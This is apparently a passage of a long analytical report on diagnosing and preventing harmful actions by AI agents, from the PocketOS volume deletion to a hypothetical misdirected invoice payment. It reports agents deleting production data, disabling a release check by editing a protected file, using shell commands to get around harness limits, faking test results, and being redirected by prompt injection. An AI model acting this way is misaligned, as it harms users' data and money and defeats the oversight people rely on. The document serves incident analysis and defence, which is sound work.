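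Excessive permissions certainly contributed. They explain why the deletion succeeded, though not why the agent attempted it. In fact, a change at any of several points would have prevented most of the harm:

| If this had been different | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The agent had asked about the mismatched credentials | No deletion |
| Only staging had used the volume, as the agent said it had guessed | Loss of test data |
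| The token had covered only staging | Railway's software refuses the request |
| The API had allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion | A short interruption |

The model, the token and the API all contributed to this failure, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause. If any one of those contributions had been missing, the production data would have survived or been easy to restore.

### What the agent's own account is worth

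Crane called the agent's explanation a confession, and it reads like one because the agent lists the principles it was given and says it violated every one.

But when Crane asked the model why it had deleted the volume, it could only continue the text in its context. That text included Crane's question, which presupposed the model's guilt, and presumably the record of what it had done. A different model given the same text might have written much the same confession.

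The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, which would be easy to check in its log. Its claim to have guessed is much harder to verify, because a guess may leave no trace there. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published the log.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can influence the action and the model writes it before anyone asks for an explanation. *Why did my model do that?* investigates models that cheated, deceived or underperformed on purpose, and recommends reading this reasoning first to form hypotheses. But the reasoning isn't proof. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) warns that it doesn't always match the process that produces a model's actions.

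Agents are often wrong even about whether they did any damage. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In another 11%, the agent made false claims about the event, such as producing fake test results or inventing recovery steps. It recognised the harm and apologised in only 21%. People are more likely to report striking failures, so these shares may not hold for ordinary ones. The PocketOS agent described the harm correctly, but that doesn't make its account of its reasons reliable.

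### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapted their framework from methods for investigating accidents in fields such as aviation. It divides causes into three kinds. System factors come from how people built the agent and stay the same from task to task. Contextual factors are specific to the situation. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, make a sound decision or carry out an action properly. The word "cognitive" doesn't imply a human-like mind.

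Applied to PocketOS, the framework gives a list of suspects and the evidence needed to test them:

| Kind of cause | Suspects in the PocketOS case | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: training, standing instructions, harness | A learned habit of working around obstacles; safeguards in Cursor that didn't stop the request | Training documentation, logs of changes to the model and harness, the standing instructions |
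| Contextual factors: task, tools, information | A token with too much access; an API without a delay; the mismatched credentials | The user's request, everything the agent read, the tool's documentation and access rights |
| Cognitive errors | Assuming that only staging used the volume; deleting instead of asking | The agent's written reasoning, outputs and tool calls |

The written reasoning and the tool calls can help with all three. An investigator also needs the model's exact version and settings for a rerun.

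System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which then lead directly to harm. An investigator who finds that the agent misunderstood something therefore still has to find out why. The cause may be a vague tool description, or training that rewarded the agent for continuing without checking.

Public information is rarely enough to determine which source caused a failure. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, the attack in which an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak internal data. They could identify the malicious email and the filters that missed it, but could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email itself, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's written reasoning.

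Privacy is a serious obstacle to keeping logs, because a complete log of an office agent contains the office's emails. Developers therefore delete logs after a while. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. If the supplier complains about a missing payment after six weeks, the developer may already have deleted its copy of the log. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent can spend money.

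### Finding the step that went wrong

With a complete log, the next task is to find the step where the failure began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. For a failed run, the decisive error is at

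$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

Suppose the invoice agent puts a made-up account number into its lookup at row 6 and sends the payment to that number at row 8. Correcting either row would prevent the wrong payment, so the decisive error is the earlier one, at row 6.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later part of the system was supposed to catch the mistake, the decisive error is where that part failed. For example, if the harness was supposed to block payments to unknown accounts, the decisive error moves from row 6 to the check after row 8. The two rules can therefore attribute the same failure to different parts of the system.

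Even with an agreed rule, experts find it hard to identify what caused a failure. Three specialists spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures in Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, the experts worked independently at first, and their agreement on the faulty step was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

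Accuracy on this task has improved quickly. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the exact step where the error occurred in 14.2% of cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reached 52.7% on the same failures. Most of that gain came from the method. The same model found the step in 17.9% of cases when it was given the whole log and simply asked for the error.

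DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one failure, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the correct table at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16 and gave the wrong total at step 19. The map connects the three steps, and comparing the first two shows that the error began at step 16.

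Complete records make it much easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen and colleagues tested a method that searches the log for relevant details, and it found the right step in 30% of cases. Without the inputs to each step and the description of the system, it did so in only 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from suspicious points raised the average to 33%.

Deng and colleagues report a much better result, 80.3%, on a newer set called Who&When Pro. But the set's creators inserted the errors artificially, which may make them easier to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier on runs from two of the agent systems in that set. Using only the reasoning in one step at a time, without the task or any other step, it still found 95% to 100% of the errors.

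On another set, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found about 55% of the natural errors. DeFA wasn't trained on the answers, and Xu and Gao found that models without such training made little use of the give-away signs tested in their study. DeFA's 80.3% may therefore reflect real skill at finding artificial errors, but about half is a better estimate of the share of natural failures it would find.

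Finding the step also doesn't identify the source. A payment to the wrong account at row 8 could come from any of the four sources. Deng and colleagues also asked their system to name the type of error, with categories such as hallucination and wrong tool arguments, and it was right at most 41% of the time. The source is hard to identify in real sessions too. Tang and colleagues studied programmers' complaints and left the cause of about a quarter of episodes undetermined.

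### Changing one thing and running it again

The best way to test an explanation is to change one thing and see whether the failure still occurs. The researchers behind *Why did my model do that?* found this by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis. An investigator can do it in a simulated copy of the firm's systems, where no real money moves:

| Change | If the wrong payments stop | If they continue |
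|---|---|---|
| Remove the command from the supplier's email but leave the invoice | The command was needed, which points to prompt injection | The agent fails without it |
| Put the correct account number in the firm's records | The agent had been filling a gap, which points to hallucination | It ignores or misreads facts that it has |
| Correct the tool, for example by making the lookup return only exact matches | The tool's results had misled the agent, which points to a tool-calling error | The problem probably lies elsewhere |
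| Say that holding an invoice counts as finishing the task | The agent had been pursuing completion, which is some evidence of misalignment | Completion wasn't the reason, or one sentence can't override the training |

The last test is the weakest because a sentence in the prompt changes the context but not the trained model. A better test is to train a second model with a different score and compare the two. Usually only the developer can do this, and it is expensive.

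An investigator could check the PocketOS confession the same way, by recreating the situation and telling the agent that production uses the volume. If the agent then left the volume alone, its claim that it guessed wrong would be more credible. If it still deleted the volume, the wrong guess was probably not the reason. A second test could replace the broad token with one that covers only staging, to see whether the agent looks for another.

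A change can alter more than the investigator intends. Deleting a command from an email also shortens the email, so it is safer to replace the command with a harmless sentence of similar length. Supplying the account number fills the gap in the agent's knowledge, but it also leaves the agent nothing to guess, so the investigator can't see whether it has a trained habit of guessing. To test for that habit, the investigator should leave the number out and tell the agent that it may stop and ask.

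Two causes can also hide each other. Suppose the email tells the agent to skip the check, but the model would have skipped it anyway to clear the invoice. Removing the command or changing the incentive alone has no effect, and the wrong payments stop only when the investigator does both.

Random variation makes all of these tests more laborious. Say the agent pays the wrong account in 10% of runs. The investigator removes the suspicious command, runs the task five times and sees no failure. If the command had made no difference at all, five clean runs would still occur with a probability of

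$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%.$$

If a task fails in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to bring the probability of seeing no failures below 5%. If it fails in 1% of runs, it takes 299. An investigator who has seen a failure only once doesn't know how common it is, so the first step is to rerun the original task many times without changing anything.

Often a change reduces failures without ending them. If the failure rates with and without the change are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and there are $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

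$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between rates of 10% and 30% is about 17 percentage points with ten runs each and 5.5 with a hundred runs each. A 20-point difference could therefore easily be due to luck with ten runs each, but this is very unlikely with a hundred.

Long tasks add another difficulty because repeated runs soon diverge. Restarting from just before the suspicious step keeps the earlier part identical, but it can't show whether something in that part caused the failure. Divergence is an even greater problem for researchers studying the model's internals. One of their methods copies internal activity from one run into another to see which part changes the outcome. This requires two closely matched runs, which are rarely possible in realistic settings, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*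 (2026), because the agent may be on different pages and at different steps in each run.

Developers can automate much of this work. Anthropic's CHIVE system looks for unexpected behaviour in transcripts and investigates each case by editing the prompt, and it has run thousands of these investigations. Anthropic describes the resulting explanations as "often compelling" but relies on the measured outcomes instead. The same approach makes sense for an agent's own account of why it failed.

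### The causes in 290 reports of file damage

Few failures are diagnosed this thoroughly, but less thorough diagnoses of many cases can still show which causes are common. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

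They found a cause in the model's behaviour in 168 reports:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files after a request to archive them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleting all the project's code after a request to delete only the files the agent had created |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | Acknowledging a rule and then skipping it |
| Evicted instruction | 28 | Losing a rule when compaction shortened the session |
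| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiping an entire drive because of misplaced quotation marks |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Leaking secrets after reading an attacker's text on a web page |

The clearest tool-calling error involved a file named "~". On many systems, that character also stands for the user's home folder, which holds nearly all their personal files. The agent tried to delete the file but didn't mark the character as a file name, so the command deleted the home folder.

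"Wrong goal" is a much vaguer category. It includes agents that changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program, which looks like reward hacking. It also includes an agent that deleted files when asked to rename them, which may have been a misreading. The 76 reports therefore can't all be counted as misalignment. The study has no separate category for hallucination, so made-up facts probably account for some of the wrong goals and scopes.

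The harness contributed to the failure in 218 reports, more than the model did. In 77 of them, the agent could use shell commands to get around limits on its other tools, for example to read a file that the harness had blocked it from opening. The user's handling of approvals contributed to the failure in 105 reports, and in 80 of those the user had turned off approval requests.

The harness figure may be too high. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm, and people who look for weaknesses tend to look in the harness. The researchers also built a file system, YoloFS, to overcome the limits of existing harnesses, and that work may have made them more alert to those limits.

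The counts also overlap. The figures for the model, harness and user add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report. Since there are only 290 reports, the model and the harness must both have contributed to at least

$$168 + 218 - 290 = 96$$

of them. That is more than half of the reports in which the model was at fault. The counts therefore can't be read as shares of a whole, and it would be wrong to conclude that 26% of the damage came from wrong goals and would disappear if models never had them. Some of it would have had another cause as well, and some of the rest would have been preventable without any change to the model.

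In one report, the user, the harness and the agent all contributed to the failure. A Cursor user wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, but the harness's deletion protection blocked it. The user turned the protection off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

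## Remedies: what works on one source and what works on all

Each source of deviation has its own remedies, and different people are in a position to apply them:

| Source | Where it arises | Remedy | Who can apply it | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Training | Better scoring, solvable tasks, credit for stopping | Developer | Shortcuts that the grader misses |
| Prompt injection | Text from outsiders | Training on attacks, filters, plans fixed before the agent reads the text | Developer, deployer | False information that contains no command |
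| Hallucination | Gaps in what the model knows or has read | Credit for "I don't know", grounding, comparing claims with the harness's record | Developer, deployer | Errors in the sources |
| Tool-calling error | The tool call or the tool's design | Clearer fields, idempotency keys, checks against the purchase order | Toolmaker, deployer | Correct calls for a wrong purpose |
| Unclear instruction | The request | Stating limits, asking questions | User, developer | Wishes the user hasn't thought of |
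| Lost instruction | Compaction | Restating the rules after each summary | Deployer | Rules that the model reads and ignores |

A small firm can decide what the agent has access to and which steps need a person, but it can't retrain the model or redesign the bank's payment tool. Even developers can't apply every remedy at full strength, because some remedies for one source may make another worse.

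### Obedience and injected commands

*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a model that follows instructions more reliably may also be more likely to follow injected ones. In the extreme case, a perfectly obedient model would carry out an injected command exactly as written. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

Comparisons between models give it little support. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's capability and the success of attacks on it, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. These models differ in many ways besides obedience. A proper test would be to train one model to obey more strictly and attack it before and after the training. Neither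 study did this.

Models can also be trained to rank instructions by their source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, with tool results, such as a supplier's email, ranked lowest. The model's average score for respecting the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Its chat quality fell slightly, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 71% to 66%.

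Training against injection can do far more damage than that. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested small open models on 97 harmless tasks. Models with two older kinds of defence training failed at the first step in 47% to 77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the untrained versions. They hadn't yet read any outside text, so they can't have been reacting to anything suspicious in it. A newer defence, Meta SecAlign, reduced task completion by only about one percentage point, so losses on this scale are avoidable.

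### Persistence and overreach

There is much better evidence that persistence can lead to overreach. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to release a new version of a program, but the release manager hadn't issued the required approval. The right response was to stop and report the missing approval.

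The researchers then added a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and sent up to six reminders when it tried to stop. The share of runs with violations rose from 38.9% to 68.8% in three open models, and from zero to 27.1% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents switched off the release check by editing a file that only the release manager was allowed to change.

The same pressure helped with legitimate work, so a developer who removed it would lose that benefit. On ten hard optimisation problems, the pressure raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%.

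Supervision reduced rule-breaking substantially, but only when the user asked questions. The open models broke the rule in 65.3% of runs when a scripted user told the agent "I trust you", and in 41.7% when the user asked it to justify each step before continuing. The lower rate was close to the rate without the added pressure. Asking for justifications did not measurably worsen results on the optimisation problems. Telling the agent to write down the basis for each decision also helped when no user was present, though it made no difference to one of the three models.

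Prompts created the persistence in these tests, and training may work differently. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer runs helped agents recover from setbacks but made them worse at some easy tasks. In several failed runs, an agent broke a working script while correcting a minor formatting issue, which is wasted effort rather than overreach. More relevantly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that the company paused access to it.

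Lee and colleagues' tasks also show a problem with ranking instructions by source. The rules were in documents, which rank below the user's request, so an agent that applied the ranking mechanically would break the rules. In the invoice case, a note in the firm's records that a bill is disputed has the same low rank as a supplier's email. The bookkeeping service can avoid the problem by putting "never pay a disputed bill" in its standing instructions, so that the note only has to establish that the bill is disputed.

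Stating the limits of a task is another easy precaution. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured unrequested actions on harmless tasks in about 7,500 runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the results, reports that Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement of what the user had authorised. The model seems to depend on that statement instead of inferring the limits from the task, so a user who forgets to include it loses the protection.

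More capable agents do not necessarily overreach more. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models stayed within their agreed limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and these rates had no clear relation to ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both measures.

### Reasoning and invented tools

Yin and colleagues found that training a model to reason before acting can make it invent more tools. The model in their main experiment still followed instructions almost as well as before, with its score on an ordinary instruction-following test falling only from 62.4 to 59.8. Training a small model to reason by imitating a larger one had the same effect. A version of Llama 3.1 trained this way invented tools in 96.3% of cases, up from 62.5%.

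These were all small open models, so the size of the trade-off in the current leading models is unknown. A harness can reject calls to tools that don't exist, but it can't stop a model from making up a tool's result in its message to the user.

### Confirmation requests and careless approval

Asking a person to confirm every action can catch errors from any source, but people stop reading the requests. Researchers knew this long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study in which few users paid attention to the permission screens of the apps they installed. Agents add another difficulty, because the request may not contain the information needed to judge the action. For example, a request to pay €4,200 for goods may not show whether they arrived.

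*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 AI agent users said they read permission requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. That sample is tiny, but a much larger experiment had a similar result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands as they went. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

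Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own files.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. Its usage data still fit the experiment. Users rarely reject a request for a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. Some users avoid the requests by turning permission checks off, which is how a quarter of interactive sessions start.

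A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A harness that widens an agent's permissions after fifty approvals might be doing so because the user stopped paying attention.

### Limits that hold whatever the cause

Some safeguards work without anyone knowing why the agent went wrong. Ordinary software applies them after the model has written its tool call, or a person does. This is what each limit would have done in the four variants of the misdirected €4,200 payment:

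| Limit | Misalignment: the agent ignores changed bank details | Injection: it obeys an email and skips the check | Hallucination: it makes up an account number | Tool-calling error: it picks a supplier with a similar name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts on file | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Pay only the account on file for the supplier on the purchase order | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
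| Separate credentials for paying and for editing supplier records | No effect alone | No effect alone | No effect alone | No effect alone |
| An employee confirms the payment | If the employee checks the account | If the employee checks the account | If the employee checks the account | If the employee checks the name |
| A one-day delay, with the option to cancel | If someone notices in time | If someone notices in time | If someone notices in time | If someone notices in time |
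| A spending cap of €10,000 a day | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Narrow permissions work best here, but their effect depends on what they check. A list of approved accounts can't catch the mix-up between two suppliers, because both suppliers' accounts are on it. Comparing the payment with the purchase order catches it, but only if the order names the right supplier and the account on file is correct.

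Separate credentials protect the records that such checks depend on. If the agent could edit those records, an injected command could make it add a stranger's account to the list and then pay that account. The payment credentials should work only for payments, unlike the token in the PocketOS case.

An employee's confirmation before an irreversible step is only as reliable as the description they see. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) cite a European rule that makes approval of an online payment valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw. They argue that agents need the same safeguard, with software producing the description from the actual tool call. Otherwise, an agent that has confused two suppliers will describe the payment under the wrong name. In a test with 15 language models as approvers, the models caught 98% of bad requests when they read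 the software's description and 30% when they read the agent's own. The software's description also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones. The test didn't include human approvers.

A delay gives people time to undo a mistake, but a supplier may not complain about a missing payment for weeks. The delay is more useful if the harness alerts someone during it, for example by emailing the accountant a list of accounts the firm is about to pay for the first time.

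The spending cap stops none of the four payments, because €4,200 is below it. Lowering it to €1,000 would stop them all, along with the correct payment. Caps are better at containing repeated losses. If the cap for each invoice equals the amount on the purchase order, a second payment after a timeout can't go through. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a limit has to apply to the total rather than to each payment, since an agent could otherwise pay a large bill in small instalments. Approval rules have the same weakness, because nobody confirms an action that the rules already allow.

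Even together, these limits would let the agent pay a disputed bill, because the bill has the right supplier, account and amount. To stop that payment, either the firm must record the dispute in a field that the harness checks, or the employee must remember the dispute.

### YoloFS: letting an agent work on changes that are not yet final

Undo is easier to provide for files than for payments. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for agents that run on the user's own computer, after studying how such agents damage files. It sits between the agent and the real files and works in three ways:

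1. Staging: YoloFS stores every change separately. The agent sees the changed files as if they were final, but the originals stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
2. Snapshots: after each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier state and try something else.
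3. Access requests: nobody can undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The answer can become a rule for that file or folder. The rule applies whatever command the agent uses, which closes the gap that shell commands leave in other harnesses.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a program that was supposed to tidy up code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected the damage in eight tasks and restored the earlier state, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

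In the other three, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. In one, a script for publishing a program copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, and Claude took this to be part of publishing. The originals were still safe at that point, so a user could have rejected the changes. Zhong and colleagues count this as preventing the harm, which is generous because people often approve changes carelessly. No real users took part in the test. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is harder to spot among thousands of legitimate changes.

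A second test measured the cost in interruptions. It consisted of 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The two Claude Code rows are the fairest comparison, because Codex and Gemini CLI ran different models. In those rows, YoloFS more than halved the interruptions without lowering the success rate. It needed no permission for work inside the project, since the user could still reject any change at the end. Codex interrupted just as rarely, but its sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it.

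YoloFS covers only files. It can't recall an email or a bank transfer, and once the agent has read a secret with permission, YoloFS can't undo that. A bookkeeping service could imitate staging by having the agent prepare payments that a person releases together at the end of the day. Once the person releases them, the firm depends on the bank and the recipient to get its money back.

### The objection that limits defeat the purpose

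An agent that keeps asking for permission saves its user little time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, argues that relying on people this way prevents full automation. Restrictions that don't involve a person have drawbacks too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new ability needs configuring. Gemini CLI's low score in the YoloFS test came mostly from a built-in policy that blocked files outside the project. Users who run into such obstacles may switch the protection off.

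A limit on an agent doesn't have to interrupt anyone. For example, if the system compares a payment with the purchase order and the two match, the employee never notices the check. YoloFS made Claude Code safer and less intrusive, at least on simple tasks.

Where a person has to decide, the harness can request fewer approvals and reserve them for more important decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. For payments, a new or changed account may be a better reason to require approval than a large amount. Suppose the agent pays 200 invoices a month, ten of them to new or changed accounts, and each approval takes €5 of staff time. Approving everything costs €1,000 a month, while approving only the ten costs €50. The employee is also more likely to read ten unusual requests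 than 200 mostly routine ones. This rule would not catch the mix-up between two existing suppliers, so the firm would still need the comparison with the purchase order.

Software can also do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though this may be partly because the most eager programmers turned it on first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users often have little or no control over such automatic reviewers.

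The objection is weak for invoices, because the firm knows in advance what a proper payment looks like. It is much stronger for open-ended work, such as an overnight research project, because nobody can list all the files and websites the agent will need. Staging suits the parts of such work that stay on the user's computer. For messages, purchases and any other action that affects anything outside it, the user has to accept either some interruptions or some risk.

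## Why deviations make responsibility hard to assign

When €4,200 goes to the wrong account, a person may have caused the loss, be to blame for it, or owe the firm compensation. Often one of these is true without the others. The employee who asked for the invoice to be paid helped to cause the loss, since there would have been no payment without the request, but may have done nothing wrong. A bank may refund a customer after a fraud that it neither caused nor could have stopped.

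*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, separates cause from blame with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills several colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she only caused the deaths. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also to blame, and others may rightly condemn or punish her. The chapter argues that it would be absurd to blame today's AI systems, because condemnation and punishment don't affect them. An agent can therefore cause a loss, but the blame must fall on people or organisations, or on nobody. The law largely governs compensation and can require it even where nobody is to blame.

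### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known case for "nobody" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It concerns machines that learn, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a learning machine does something that nobody could have predicted, neither its maker nor its operator had enough control or knowledge.
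3. So nobody is to blame.

Responsibility for an ordinary machine can be assigned because its maker can describe what it will do. Matthias argues that the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as described. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The maker of a learning machine can't fully describe what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

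Unlike that lift, most AI agents have parameters that stay fixed while they work. But a developer still can't tell from the parameters what a model will do in every new context, and other people write most of the context. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to agents and says that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. In the invoice case, the AI company never saw the invoice, the bookkeeping service wrote rules but didn't choose the payment, and the employee expected the supplier to get the money.

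### Objections and replies

The handbook chapter rejects the first premise as Matthias understands it. If a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, their control over the decision to drive is enough to make them responsible, even though they had no control over the car at that moment. A firm that lets an agent make payments has likewise chosen to take a risk.

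Matthias answers that society can't realistically do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. That is a poor defence for an invoice agent, since firms paid their bills before such agents existed. A better reply is that a choice within someone's control can still be reasonable. The driver puts other people in serious danger for convenience, whereas the employee may be using a tool that the firm supplied and makes fewer mistakes than a clerk. Someone who controls the decision to delegate is to blame only if that decision or the precautions were careless.

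One objection to the second premise is that people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular instance. Someone who uses a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will crash, but does know that it might hit a cyclist. Matthias dismisses this sort of statistical knowledge in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error.

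That seems too quick. A company can take precautions against a predictable number of failures without knowing which payments will fail. Suppose an agent misdirects one payment in 50,000, independently each time. For a bookkeeping service whose agents make 100,000 payments a month, the chance of at least one misdirected payment in a month is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

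For an employee who pays 20 invoices a month, it is about 0.04%. The service should expect a loss that the employee can reasonably ignore. The claim that nobody had enough foresight is therefore much weaker for companies than for their users. That claim also gets weaker over time. After the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, no developer can plausibly say that an agent working around a restriction was unforeseeable.

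The chapter concedes that there may still be a responsibility gap when a harm really was unforeseeable. There may also be no one to blame when everyone took reasonable precautions against a known kind of failure and it happened anyway. Ordinary accidents can happen this way too, and Matthias himself notes that society often shares their cost through taxes and insurance.

Another objection is that people can accept responsibility in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a researcher whose agent handles her correspondence. She can't check dozens of messages an hour, but she can set the agent's goals and limits beforehand, decide when it must ask her, and then review its work and revise the rules. By taking on this role, she accepts a duty to guard against certain harms, such as leaks of unpublished work. If such a harm occurs, she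 has to answer for it even if her rules were good.

This builds on Kiener's view, in *AI and Responsibility*, that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. Kiener gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and what care he took.

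The philosopher Shoemaker disagrees, arguing that a careful driver who could not have foreseen the accident had no chance to respond to the reasons against what he did. Kiener replies that the driver had that chance earlier, when he could take precautions. This is a good argument for a duty to explain, but it does not refute Matthias's conclusion about blame. It is quite possible that nobody is to blame for a misdirected payment but three companies still owe the firm an explanation. Baum and colleagues admit that written rules and regular reviews can create a false sense of control if they become a ritual.

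Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap would be so bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome, and the handbook chapter points out that a programmer can often prevent a fault from recurring without anyone being punished. But somebody has to find the fault first, and a company that expects no blame has less reason to look for faults.

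### Who is to blame in the invoice case

The candidates change with the source of the failure:

| Why the money went to the wrong account | Main candidate | To blame if | Probably not to blame if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: training favoured cleared invoices over correct ones | The developer | It knew of the habit or never tested for it | Careful tests showed no sign of it |
| Prompt injection: an email told the agent to skip the check | The attacker, and whoever left the agent exposed | The attacker in any case; the bookkeeping service if its agent could pay any account | The service had blocked unknown accounts and the attacker found an unknown flaw |
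| Hallucination: the agent made up an account number | The bookkeeping service | It passed the number to the bank unchecked | Its check failed because of someone else's fault |
| Tool-calling error: the agent took the first of two similar suppliers | Whoever built the lookup tool or the harness | The result didn't make clear that there were two matches | The result made it clear and the model ignored it |
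| Vague request or excessive access | The employee or the firm | A clearer request or narrower access was easy to arrange | The service offered no narrower access |

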